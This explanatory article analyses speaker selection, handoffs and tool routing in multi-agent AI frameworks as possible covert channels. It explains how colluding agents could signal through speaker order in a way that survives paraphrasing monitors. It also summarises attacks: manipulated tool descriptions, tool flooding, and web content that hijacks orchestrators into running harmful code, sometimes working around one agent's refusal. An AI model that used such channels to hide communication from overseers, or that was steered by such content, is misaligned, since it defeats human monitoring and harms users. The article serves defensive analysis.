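# Speaker selection, handoffs and task routing as covert channels in multi-agent AI systems

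## What a covert channel is and how a routing decision can be one

In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver deliberately pass information through something that was not built for communication. Security researchers have studied such channels since the 1970s, mostly in operating systems, where two programs that are not allowed to communicate can still signal through a file lock or the load on a processor. In systems made of several language models, the choice of which one acts next could also be a covert channel.

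A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text, to work on a task in a loop. On each pass, the agent reads the situation, writes a message or calls a tool such as a search engine, and reads the result. A multi-agent system puts several agents to work on one job, usually with different instructions, so that one plans, another writes code and another checks it. A routing decision is a choice of who speaks next, who receives a subtask or which tool to call. In a group chat, the component that picks the next speaker is the selector, which may be a fixed rule, a function or another language model. In other systems, an agent chooses its own successor and passes control to it, which is called a handoff.

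A routing decision sends work to one of several possible places, and anyone who sees which one was chosen learns something. If one agent can influence the choice and another knows how to read it, the two have a channel, even if every message they write is harmless. The sequence of routing decisions is then the carrier, the observable pattern whose variation holds the information.

### The bill and the prison

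On the shared computers of the early 1970s, one user's program could call a service that someone else had written. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could stop such a service from passing the customer's data to the service's owner, and named this the confinement problem. Ordinary access rules deal with crude leaks, such as copying the data into the owner's directory. A leak through the service's bill is harder to prevent because the owner must receive a copy of the bill.

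Suppose the job costs about 40 dollars and no customer would query a bill between 40.00 and 40.99. The service can then use the cents to tell the owner which of a hundred values a field in the customer's data has. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He proposed letting the customer determine the bill from published specifications, much like a purchase order, with the service free to refuse the job.

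*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies the example to language-model agents, but assumes that the customer can no longer recompute the bill and can only check that it looks roughly plausible. Routing decisions, too, can usually be checked only for plausibility. Someone reading the log can see that handing a draft to the editor was reasonable, but hardly anyone could show that the fact-checker would have been the wrong choice.

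Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel and kept "covert" for effects that are not meant to pass information, such as a program's effect on the system load. Later usage is broader. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983), a covert channel uses anything that people do not normally regard as a container for data, and the name of the next speaker fits that description well. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, adds in its entry for *covert channel* that the two parties cooperate and that the transfer violates the system's security policy. So a system needs some rule about who may tell whom what before it can have a covert channel.

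A decade after Lampson, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a different problem. Two accomplices are in prison cells far apart. They may exchange messages through the warden's agents, but the warden allows only messages that he can read in full and finds harmless. He may also alter or forge messages. To plan an escape, the prisoners have to hide the plan inside messages that look innocent. Simmons called this hidden communication a subliminal channel.

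Lampson's service must not communicate with its owner about the customer's data at all, whereas Simmons's prisoners may communicate as long as the warden can read their messages. Both situations occur in multi-agent systems. An agent with access to medical records may be forbidden to communicate with an agent that browses the open web, which is Lampson's problem. More often, the agents share a conversation, and a monitor (the person or program that inspects their messages, calls and logs) has the warden's role. Kemmerer held that a channel matters only between parties who must not communicate directly. That is right for Lampson's problem but too narrow for Simmons's, where the concern is covert communication between parties who are allowed to talk.

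### Signals and leaks

Szefer (2018), in *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses*, distinguishes covert channels from side channels by the sender's intention. In a covert channel the sender means to communicate, while in a side channel information leaks unintentionally as a by-product of how the system works. Yan's (2025) lecture slides, *Covert and Side Channels*, give the number of pizzas ordered as an everyday example of a side channel. Someone who counts the pizzas delivered to a building can infer something about what is going on inside, though nobody ordered them as a signal.

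Routing leaks information in the same way. In a clinic's system, anyone who can see a handoff from the intake agent to the oncology agent learns a good deal about the patient, even without access to the patient's record. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes the same weakness in web agents, where a site's owner can infer an agent's current subtask from the links it requests.

Intention is a more useful test than the data's location for telling covert channels from side channels in routing. A defender sees the same list of names whether or not the signal is deliberate, and needs to know whether somebody at the sending end will adapt when the defence changes. Metere (2026) uses location instead in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, which presents a design for a filter on agents' outgoing traffic. Metere calls it a covert channel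 when data is hidden in a message's content, and a side channel when the data is in the timing, size, count or order of messages. Under that definition, a deliberate signal in the order of speakers would be a side channel.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Signals and leaks are both measured in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A selector that tosses a fair coin to choose between two agents produces one bit per turn. With eight equally likely agents, it produces three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the agent it picked. With n equally likely agents, it produces log₂ n bits.

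Real selectors have habits, and entropy takes these into account. It is the average uncertainty about a choice before anyone sees it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A selector that gives the turn to the coder nine times in ten and to the tester once in ten has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits per turn, less than half of what the coin toss gives. A selector that always picks the coder has an entropy of zero. The cover distribution is the pattern the routing would show if nobody were signalling. Its entropy is the most information a sender can put into a turn without disturbing that pattern.

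High entropy alone reveals nothing, since a coin toss is as uncertain as a two-way choice can be and has no connection with any secret. The connection is what mutual information measures. It is the uncertainty about a secret S, minus the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the routing decision R:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

Suppose the secret is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so H(S) is one bit, and the next speaker is either the analyst or the editor. If "yes" always selects the analyst and "no" always selects the editor, the observer learns the secret and the mutual information is one bit. If a coin flip picks the speaker, the mutual information is zero. If "yes" selects the analyst three times in four and "no" selects the analyst one time in four, an observer who sees the analyst can be 75% confident that the secret is "yes". About 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain,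 so the routing decision reveals about 0.19 bits.

One turn carries little information, but a conversation has many turns. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send information reliably through a noisy channel, however faint the effect, as long as it is not zero. The capacity of a given routing scheme, meaning the most information it can carry, depends on further details of the system.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines hidden communication as requiring mutual information above zero between the secret message and the receiver's estimate of it. Metere uses mutual information to measure what still gets past a defence, with a statistical correction because estimates from a limited sample tend to be above zero even when there is no connection. Mutual information does not measure intent. The clinic's handoffs have high mutual information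 with the diagnosis although no one there is signalling, so a positive value alone does not show that a covert channel is in use.

### What rewording does not reach

An obvious defence against hidden messages is to have a second model paraphrase each message before passing it on, keeping the meaning but discarding the wording that might carry a signal. Postal censors rephrased telegrams in the same way during the Second World War. One is said to have changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and received a reply asking whether father was dead or deceased, suggesting that the original wording was a code.

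Even inside messages, paraphrasing works only partly as a defence. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tested it on signals in simple features of a text, such as the case of its headings or the format of its lists. Before any rewording, a decoder read every signal correctly. A mild paraphraser left the heading signal fully readable and the list signal readable 96% of the time. An aggressive one reduced these rates to 61% and 74%, but also damaged content the reader needed for a decision. Signals in the meaning itself survive because paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning. Motwani and colleagues call paraphrasing insufficient for much the same reason, and add that it often lowers task performance.

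Paraphrasing the messages in a group chat does not change the order of speakers, however thorough the paraphrase. In a chat about a sales report, a planner might ask for last quarter's figures, an analyst answer that sales rose by four per cent, a reviewer ask where the number comes from, and the analyst name the ledger. Even if a paraphraser replaced every phrase in these four messages, the order would still be planner, analyst, reviewer, analyst. If an editor could just as well have taken the third turn, the choice of the reviewer over the editor can carry up to one bit, which paraphrasing does not remove.

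Each turn is a pair (sᵢ, mᵢ) of a speaker and a message. The paraphraser replaces mᵢ with f(mᵢ) and leaves sᵢ unchanged. A receiver therefore computes the same result from s₁ to s₄ as before, and the mutual information between a secret and the recorded order of speakers stays the same for any f. Within a single program, information conveyed by the path the program takes, rather than by the data it copies, is called an implicit flow.

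Paraphrasing may change who is selected next if the selector is a language model that reads the conversation after it has been reworded. A sender who relies on particular wording to steer the selector then loses some control. Steering by content probably preserves most of that control, since a question about sources, for example, still tends to bring in whoever knows the sources. An agent that names its successor directly in a handoff keeps full control.

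Metere runs into the same limit with images. Scrubbing every image in a batch leaves their order unchanged, so the design has a separate step that puts them into a standard order. The turns of a conversation can't be sorted this way, because each turn answers the ones before it.

### Four conditions

A routing decision can serve as a covert channel only if all of the following hold.

1. The sender can influence the choice. Under a rotation that the developer fixed in advance, no agent can.
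2. The receiver can observe the choice, or at least some consequence of it. An agent that sees the whole conversation sees every speaker's name, while an agent that works on an isolated subtask may learn only that its own turn has come.
3. More than one option is acceptable. If a single tool can read the database and the task needs the database, any other call is a visible mistake.
4. Sender and receiver share a convention for reading the choice. Without one, the reviewer's turn is just the reviewer's turn.

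Kemmerer's classic earlier criteria, written for operating systems, require that the sending and receiving processes have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, that the sender can force it to change, that the receiver can detect the change, and that some mechanism starts the exchange and keeps its events in sequence. Both lists include influence and observation. Sequencing took some ingenuity on a 1970s machine. One of Lampson's examples needs three files to send a single stream of bits, and two of them serve only as clocks. A group chat already provides a sequence, because all participants see the turns in more or less the same order.

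The sender needs room for choice because its signal has to pass for ordinary behaviour in front of the warden. Kemmerer does not list this requirement, but Schroeder de Witt makes the same one when he asks for sufficient entropy in the channel.

The shared convention, which looks like the hardest condition to meet, may be easier to establish than it appears. Motwani and colleagues say that both sides must know the set of symbols and the rules for encoding and decoding in every form of hidden communication they consider. Developers or an attacker can put these into both agents' instructions. The agents may also arrive at them separately, by each choosing the option that seems most obvious, which game theorists call a focal point. How often agents manage this with routing is an empirical question.

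Most routing carries no hidden message; the coder, for example, gets the turn because there is code to write. But many ordinary systems meet the four conditions that make a covert channel possible, because a useful selector has to respond to what the agents write and usually has more than one sensible option. Kemmerer found the same in operating systems, where many such channels are a necessary part of normal operation. He advised estimating how much each channel could transmit and then blocking it, adding noise or ignoring it.

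Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, also warns against counting every channel that an analysis turns up, because some are artefacts of the method. In one of the guide's examples, the system's "read" and "write" commands share internal code, and inspecting that code shows flows that "read" can never trigger because they depend on a setting that only "write" uses. In the guide's terms, a potential channel becomes a real one when somebody can find a working scenario for it. Such a scenario shows that somebody could use the channel, but evidence that anybody does has to come from the behaviour of the particular system.

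## How frameworks choose the next speaker, the delegate and the tool

Whether an agent can influence a routing decision, and how many options the decision has, depends first on the software that runs the agents. Many developers use a framework, a code library that passes messages between agents, calls the language models and determines whose turn it is. Besides group chats with a selector and handoffs between agents, frameworks offer delegation, in which a coordinator assigns another agent a subtask and gets the result back.

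The group chat in AutoGen, an open-source framework first released as a public preview in September 2023, now exists in several versions. An auditor may meet any of them, because older systems keep running on the older code. AG2 split off from the AutoGen code in November 2024 and has since split again. According to AG2's *Release History*, the original group chat belongs to AG2 Classic, which receives only critical and security fixes, while development continues in AG2 1.0 and later versions, which have a different design. Microsoft's current framework is Agent Framework, which the programming blog The Best C# Programmer in the World describes as a combination of AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft library. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that group chat and handoff are stable in the framework's two languages, Python and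 .NET.

### Selecting a speaker in a group chat

AG2's *GroupChat* describes a group chat in AG2 Classic as a loop. A manager selects an agent, the agent sends the manager a message, and the manager broadcasts it to all the other agents. The loop ends when an agent writes an agreed stop word or the chat reaches its round limit, which is ten by default.

The developer can choose among four built-in ways to select the next speaker. Round-robin selection follows the order in which the developer listed the agents, and random selection picks an agent at random. Neither depends on what the agents write. In manual selection, a person chooses at every turn. In automatic selection, the default, a language model chooses.

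For automatic selection, the manager builds a prompt from three parts. The first is an instruction that lists the available roles, describes each one, and tells the model to read the conversation and select the next role from a list of names. The second is the conversation so far. The third is an instruction that repeats the request and ends with the words "Only return the role."

The developer writes each description as a short note, such as "Creates or revises lesson plans." If an agent has no description, the manager uses the agent's full instructions instead, which may not work as well, according to AG2. The descriptions normally go only to the selector. The agents learn about each other from the conversation, unless the developer turns on introductions, which send every agent's name and description to the whole group. The developer can also transform the messages before the selector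 reads them, so the selector and the agents may see different text.

Language models do not always answer with a bare name, so AG2 checks the reply. It sets up a small separate chat between the selector and a validator, which counts the agents' names in the selector's answer. If there is exactly one, that agent speaks next. If there are several, the validator asks again and gives rules for deciding, in order of priority:

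1. If the text identifies its own speaker, as in "As the…", take that name.
2. If the text refers to the "next" speaker, take that name.
3. Otherwise, take the first name in the text.

If the selector gives no name, the validator sends a reminder with the same rules and the list of accepted names. Both follow-up messages tell the selector not to give a reason. By default, after two failed retries, the manager gives the turn to the next agent in the list.

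The console prints the next speaker's name, and each message in the history carries its author's name, but neither shows whether the model or this fallback made the choice. A verbose setting, off by default, prints the selector's replies and whether each attempt succeeded. These replies usually contain only a name, because the selector is prompted for nothing else, so an auditor who wants to know why the reviewer got the turn has to reconstruct the reason from the conversation.

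AutoGen selects speakers in much the same way as AG2 Classic. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, a documentation page from 2024, describes a model that chooses the next speaker based on the conversation history and the participants' roles and descriptions. The framework then checks that the model's answer picks exactly one participant. Developers can change the selection prompt, but Microsoft specifies that it must still contain the roles, the participants and the history. Unlike AG2 Classic, AutoGen doesn't let the same agent speak twice in a row by default, which removes one option from every turn after the first.

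When an agent requests a function (code that another agent can run), AG2 Classic also limits the next speaker, by default, to agents that have that function. If only one agent has it, the request determines who speaks next.

### Selecting with a function

A developer can write a custom function to pick the speaker. AG2 calls the function after every reply and passes it the last speaker and the whole chat. The function returns an agent, the name of a built-in method to use for this turn, or nothing, which ends the chat.

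AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows* gives an example with a planner, an engineer who writes code, an executor who runs it, a scientist who reads papers and a human administrator. The administrator always speaks after the planner. If the administrator's reply contains the word "Approve", the engineer goes next. Otherwise, the planner revises the plan. If the engineer's message contains a Python code block, the executor goes next. Otherwise, the engineer gets another turn. If the code fails, the engineer has to improve it. If it runs, the scientist takes over and then reports to the administrator.

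No language model takes part in these choices, and the same conversation always produces the same next speaker, except in unforeseen cases, where the choice is random. The engineer can still bring in the executor by including a code block, or keep the turn by leaving it out. Replacing a model with ordinary code makes a selector easier to predict, but does not by itself stop the agents from steering it.

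Microsoft's Agent Framework offers a similar choice. A central orchestrator picks each speaker, and the developer can give it a selection function that takes the participants, the round number and the conversation, and returns a name. In one sample, the researcher keeps the turn until its message contains "I have finished", and then the writer goes next. Alternatively, the developer can make the orchestrator an agent with its own instructions and tools. In the sample instructions, it should start with the researcher, let the writer put the answer together and finish only after both have contributed meaningfully.

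After each turn, the orchestrator broadcasts the response to the other agents, then selects the next speaker. The finished workflow returns the messages with their authors' names, so its normal output includes the order of speakers.

### Transition graphs and the five-agent example

Unless the developer restricts it, any agent in an AG2 Classic group chat may follow any other. A transition graph lists, for each agent, who may speak next, or alternatively who may not. At each turn, the manager offers the selecting model only the permitted names. This becomes more useful as the group grows, because five agents allow 20 ordered pairs of different speakers and fifteen allow 210. (AG2 calls this growth exponential, though it is quadratic.)

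In one example from AG2's *FSM*, a notebook on transition graphs, nine agents in three teams must add up the chocolates they hold. Ordinary members can pass the turn only to their two teammates, while a team's leader can also pass it to the other two leaders. Agents suggest the next speaker by ending a message with "NEXT" and a name. This tag works because the selector reads the conversation and can act on the suggestion, not because the code treats the tag specially.

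AG2's *FSM Group Chat* is a smaller, complete example with five agents, named User, Planner, Engineer, Executor and Critic. FSM stands for finite-state machine, a model of a system that is in one state at a time and moves between states under set conditions. Here, each speaker is a state. User starts with the number 1, and the agents' only task is to add one to the previous number. An agent that receives 20 instead writes "TERMINATE", which ends the chat. The chat can last up to 25 rounds.

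| Last speaker | Permitted next speaker | Rule in the agents' descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| User | Planner | No choice to make |
| Planner | Engineer | No choice to make |
| Engineer | Critic or Executor | Executor if the Engineer's number is a multiple of 3, otherwise Critic |
| Critic | Engineer or Planner | Planner if the Critic's number is a multiple of 5, otherwise Engineer |
| Executor | Engineer | No choice to make |

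Software enforces the permitted transitions, but the selecting model has to apply the rules about multiples, which are written in plain English in the agents' descriptions. Giving the Critic the turn after the Engineer had said 9 would break one of these rules, but the graph would allow it. According to AG2, both the graph and the descriptions are essential.

The model made no such mistake in the published run. The chat took 21 messages, so the turn passed 20 times, and 15 times the graph allowed two possible next speakers. The Executor followed the Engineer after the numbers 3, 9 and 15, and the Planner returned only at the end, after the Critic had reached 20. Someone who saw only the speakers' names could therefore tell which of the Engineer's numbers were multiples of three, although no agent in the example is signalling.

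AG2 1.0 has kept the transition graph and made it central to the design. According to AG2's *Migration · Group Chat*, a central hub replaces the manager and checks every message against the graph, which now consists of rules, each with a condition and a target. In one example, a triage agent sorts incoming requests and can call a tool named `escalate`. If it does, a security reviewer speaks next; otherwise, a general responder does. A developer can also write a target in Python, such as one that sends the turn to a security agent whenever the last message contains "security".

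The new version also keeps better records. For each conversation, the hub writes a log that a developer can use to replay it, and a separate audit log. When a conversation ends, the hub logs an event with the reason, such as the chat reaching its maximum number of turns.

### Handoffs as tools

The triage agent in AG2's example redirects the conversation with its own tool call. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, handles all handoffs this way. The developer gives an agent a list of other agents it may hand over to, and the SDK presents each one to the model as a tool. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent named Refund Agent becomes the tool `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The model may call that tool, call a different one, or continue the conversation itself.

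The model chooses a tool based on each tool's name and description, along with its own instructions and the conversation. In the Python version of OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the default description names the agent that will take over the request and includes the developer's note on that agent's speciality, if there is one. The developer can also enable a handoff only under certain conditions. The SDK hides disabled handoffs from the model, so the set of options can change during a conversation.

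Each standard handoff tool in the SDK leads to one fixed agent, so a developer who wants three possible destinations registers three tools and lets the model choose. The developer can also have the model attach details to the call, such as a reason, a language or a priority. For example, a triage agent might send a customer to the refund agent with the reason "duplicate_charge" and a high priority. The SDK passes these details to a function that can log them, but they don't change the destination. A logged reason is more than AG2's automatic selector provides, but the model writes it and may not give the real one.

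By default, the next agent receives the entire conversation, including the tool call that handed control to it. The developer can change this with an input filter, a function that edits the history before the next agent receives it. The filter gets the history in three parts: what came before the current run, what the run produced before the current turn, and what the current turn added. One ready-made filter removes all tool calls. The Python SDK can also condense the earlier conversation into a single summary message.

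A filter can shorten what the next agent reads while the session history keeps the whole conversation, so a monitor can't infer from the history that the agent read all of it.

Agent Framework also uses handoff tools, and a graph defines which handoffs are allowed. In Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), the developer declares which agents may hand off to which, and the framework gives each agent one tool for each permitted successor. The example is an online shop with agents for triage, orders, returns and fraud. Triage can hand off to orders or returns, which can hand off to each other or back to triage. Only returns can hand off to fraud, and fraud can hand off to no other agent. The tool for handing off from returns to fraud has the description "Suspected return fraud or abuse.", which indicates when the model should use it.

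In the framework's .NET version, an agent can hand off only where the developer has declared a connection. The Python version lets every agent hand off to every other if the developer declares no connections. Without declared connections, the same design can therefore give agents very different handoff options in the two languages.

An agent can also answer without handing off, and control then normally returns to the user. The returns agent in the shop therefore has four options, since it can hand off to any of three agents or reply itself. Microsoft notes that a developer can't just force a handoff every time, because an agent that must always call the handoff tool can't produce a useful answer. In an experimental autonomous mode in Python, the framework replies in the user's place with a standard message telling the agent to continue.

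Microsoft's Agent Framework differs from OpenAI's default in what other agents see of a handoff. According to Microsoft, agents broadcast their messages, but not their tool calls, to the whole group, and the framework removes handoff calls from the history before it reaches the next agent. Microsoft says it removes them because they might confuse the model. The Python version emits an event that names the source and target of each handoff, so a monitor with access to the event stream can read the routing directly, while an agent has to infer it from who speaks.

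### Delegation and tool choice

In a handoff, the first agent passes the conversation to another agent, whereas in delegation it keeps the conversation. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends choosing between them based on which agent should own the final answer. If a customer asks for a refund, for example, the refund agent replies to the customer after a handoff. With delegation, which OpenAI calls using agents as tools, the main agent gets a result from the refund agent and writes the reply itself.

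Delegates also tend to receive less context than agents that take over through a handoff, and may see little beyond their assignment. In Agent Framework, an agent that receives a handoff gets the whole conversation, while a primary agent that delegates may pass on only what the subtask needs. AG2 runs each delegated task on its own stream of events.

Docker's *Transfer Task Tool* describes how an agent delegates work to sub-agents. Once a developer has listed an agent's sub-agents, the agent gets a tool named `transfer_task`, which takes three arguments: the sub-agent's name, a description of the task and a description of the expected result. The agent then waits for the sub-agent to finish and receives the result as the tool's response. Another tool lets sub-agents work in the background, in parallel.

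Sub-agents can delegate in turn, up to ten levels deep, but not to an agent already in the chain, so if A has delegated to B, B cannot delegate back to A. If B tries, Docker's software returns an error to B and doesn't start the sub-agent. The coordinator can therefore choose freely only within its list and these limits.

In Agent Framework's magentic pattern, a manager agent makes a plan, assigns work to specialist agents, checks progress after each round and revises the plan if the team gets stuck. In Microsoft's example, which compares the energy use of three AI models, the manager first asks a researcher to find the numbers and then gives the calculations to a coder. The developer chooses the specialists and limits the number of rounds, stalls and restarts, but the manager decides who does each task.

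A model chooses a tool the same way it chooses a delegate. It receives a set of options with descriptions and returns a choice with arguments, which the framework carries out. A database tool returns records, a sub-agent returns a report, and a handoff tool changes which agent speaks next. Even a system with a single agent can therefore make routing decisions. For example, the agent may choose between a web search and a company archive to answer a question, just as a coordinator chooses between two researchers.

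The frameworks differ in where the choice appears. OpenAI's SDK and Agent Framework create a separate handoff tool for each destination, so the tool's name shows where the work went. Docker's `transfer_task` and the general handoff tool that AG2 gives a coordinator each keep the same name and take the destination as an argument. A monitor that records only tool names would therefore not show where these two tools sent the work.

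### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Decider | Option set | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin selection | The order of the developer's list | One agent per turn | Author's name on each message |
| Random selection | Chance | The agents in the chat | Author's name on each message |
| Manual selection | A person | The agents in the chat | Author's name on each message |
| Automatic selection in AG2 Classic | A language model, with list order as the fallback | All agents, or those the transition graph permits | Author's name on each message; the selector's replies only in verbose mode |
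| Selection by function | The developer's code, which can read the messages | Any agent in the chat; in AG2 Classic also a built-in method or the end of the chat | Author's name on each message |
| Workflow in AG2 1.0 | The graph's rules, which can respond to an agent's tool call or message | The targets in the graph | A log for each conversation and a separate audit log |
| Handoff | The agent that is speaking | The available destinations, or no handoff | OpenAI: the call and its output in the session history. Agent Framework in Python: an event with source and target |
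| Delegation | The coordinator | The listed sub-agents, or no delegation | The call, with the sub-agent's name and task, and the result |
| Tool choice | The agent that is speaking | The tools available to it, or no call | The call, with its arguments, and the result |

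## Who can influence a routing decision and who can see it

A framework sets the options at each turn. A channel can exist only if a sender can affect which option is chosen and a receiver can see the result. People and programs outside the conversation can have these abilities too, including whoever wrote a tool's description, the company that runs the tool, and the owner of any web page that an agent reads.

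### Direct and indirect influence

An agent that hands off, delegates or calls a tool decides the next step itself. The selector in a group chat also decides directly, so a selector that is a language model could be a sender, and may be the best-informed one. In the systems that *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tests for data leaks, only the central orchestrator has a complete view and knows all the agents below it.

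Other participants in a group chat influence who speaks next indirectly, through the text that the selector reads. If the selector is a function that looks for a code block, as in AG2's example, a participant has nearly full control. If the selector is a language model, a message only makes some choices more likely. Suppose an analyst can end its turn with a question about sources or a question about layout, and the selector picks the fact-checker 80% of the time after the first and 30% after the second. The analyst can change the fact-checker's chance of being picked by 50 percentage points. If both figures were 80%, the analyst would have no influence on this choice, although the fact-checker would speak more often.

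An agent can also change the routing by failing. *Kaer* (2026) describes a design for multi-agent systems in which agents are not allowed to communicate directly. A central orchestrator gives each subtask to one agent and passes the outputs along. If an output is missing or suggests that the subtask failed, the orchestrator makes a new plan, which may bring in different agents. Failing gives an agent only crude control over the routing, and a monitor will notice an agent that keeps failing.

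### Descriptions written in advance

Whoever writes a tool's description can influence routing before the conversation starts. Many applications get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside servers. The application requests a list of tools from each server, and the model chooses among them by name, description and input format, all of which the server's owner writes.

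Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool, added a copy of that tool, and edited only the copy's description. They ran every request with the tools in both orders because position alone has a large effect. When two tools had identical descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

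With order balanced out, adding one sentence made models use the edited copy of a tool about seven times as often as the original. The sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged the model to use it whenever possible. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about twelve. The added sentence had a larger effect on the reasoning model o4-mini, which used tools with it 17 times as often as their competitors. Other edits worked only on some models. Mentioning a well-known company made GPT-4.1 use a tool more often but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

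The effect also appears among tools that are not copies of each other. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used ten tasks with five real services for each, so a service initially received about 20% of the calls on average. A simplified version of Faghih and colleagues' combined edit raised the edited service's share to between 38% and 90%, depending on the model. *ToolTweak* also introduced an automatic method that rewrites a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using the tool's share of calls as feedback. Its best round reached 82% with a DeepSeek model, but on average it did no better than the simplified edit. Paraphrasing the descriptions reduced the bias, so it can weaken one way of influencing the order of speakers, even though paraphrasing messages leaves that order unchanged.

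Newer models still respond to descriptions, though not all in the same way. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave five models a choice between a legitimate tool and an attacker's tool on another MCP server. They varied the name, description and input format of the attacker's tool in twelve combinations. A tool with little resemblance to the legitimate one was mostly harmless. The attack worked best when the tool had the same name, a description that fitted the task and a compatible format. Under those conditions, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's tool, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both. Some of these errors reflect missing information more than poor judgment, because a copied name and description don't show a model which provider the user meant.

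Agents have descriptions too. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in 2025, an agent's provider publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills partly in free text. An orchestrator reads this text before deciding whether to call the agent. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that a digital signature can prove who published a card, but not that its claims are true. They probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, which means few organisations were exposing agents publicly this way.

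Even a short label may affect which subagent receives work. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which an orchestrator could consult four subagents, one of them with a harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent, such as whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. When the researchers reversed the family labels, the harmful subagent received work in 77.7% of tasks, up from 62.3%, and the orchestrator obtained that subagent's risky answer in 74.6% of tasks, up from 25.9%. However, in the examples the paper gives, the models behind the labels also change, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

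A provider can also influence which tools the model can choose from. Systems with thousands of tools usually search for a few that match the request and show only those to the model. *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attacker who registers enough tools to crowd the legitimate ones out of this shortlist. GPT-4o then chose one of the attacker's tools in 84.8% of cases. It declined to choose any tool in 7.0%, which still left the user without access to the legitimate ones.

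A description that never changes can make routing depend on what the agents learn later, even though it can't contain that information. If a tool's description recommends the tool for cancer patients, each call to it hints at a diagnosis, as the clinic's handoffs to the oncology agent do. This is true even if the provider only wants the tool to be called when it is suitable.

### Content from outside

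An outsider with no agent or tool in the system can still influence the selector if an agent reads a web page, file or email that the outsider wrote. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this control-flow hijacking. The content causes the agent that reads it to give the orchestrator a false report about the state of the task, and the orchestrator responds by calling an agent that the task did not need.

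The experiments tested three kinds of orchestrator from AutoGen and one each from CrewAI and MetaGPT, all open-source frameworks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but CrewAI ran only with the two OpenAI models. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page that led to harmful code. Averaged over the models, the system ran the code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. One combination of orchestrator and model ran it every time. Older attacks, which plant instructions for a single agent, succeeded in at most 1% of attempts on the same systems.

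These rates count how often the code ran, which only approximates how often the content redirected the orchestrator. AutoGen's round-robin chat, which has a fixed order of speakers, had the same 58% rate as its most elaborate orchestrator. The page could not change who spoke next in the round-robin chat, so it must have changed what the agents did with their turns. Where AutoGen chose the speaker, an attack normally succeeded only if AutoGen gave a turn to the agent that runs code. The rates for the two orchestrators that chose speakers, 58% and 64%, therefore give a rough idea of how often an attack reached that step, but they don't show how often the agent would have had a turn anyway.

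Triedman and colleagues blame the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agent that reads the page reports it honestly, but the orchestrator trusts the report because it comes from another agent in the system. Safety training in the individual models did not prevent this. In some runs, one agent refused a harmful action and the rest of the system worked around the refusal.

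The models in these tests date from 2024, and current ones may resist better. But *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, introduced the company's own collection of demonstrations of the same kind of attack, so the weakness does not depend on one research group's set-up.

### Steering and signalling

An attacker who always steers the work to the same agent has influence but sends no message. Take a web page that brings in the code executor every time anyone reads it. The routing decision R is then the same whatever the secret S may be, so the mutual information I(S; R) is zero. A page that succeeds only 58% of the time transmits nothing either, as long as the rate is the same for every value of the secret:

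P(R | S = yes) = P(R | S = no)

To signal, a sender has to steer the routing differently depending on what it knows. The experiments with tool descriptions and hijacking measured how often someone could get a particular tool chosen or action taken, so they did not test this. To test signalling, researchers would give the sender a random secret, let it influence the routing, and check how often a receiver who sees only the routing can recover the secret. High success rates in steering make such a test worth running because they show that a sender could have the necessary control.

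### Four kinds of observer

What a receiver can learn depends on its position in the system.

| Observer | What it sees of the routing | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A participant in a group chat | Every speaker's name, in order | The options that the selector passed over |
| An agent that sees only its own calls | When its turn comes, and what it receives | Who worked in between |
| A tool server | Calls to its own tools, with their arguments and times | Calls to other servers, and the conversation |
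| A reader of the full log | Every recorded decision, in many conversations | Whatever the framework did not record |

A participant in a broadcast group chat sees more of the routing than any agent except the orchestrator. It sees every choice soon after the selector makes it, without any special access. However, Triedman and colleagues describe agents in all the systems they tested as seeing only part of the history.

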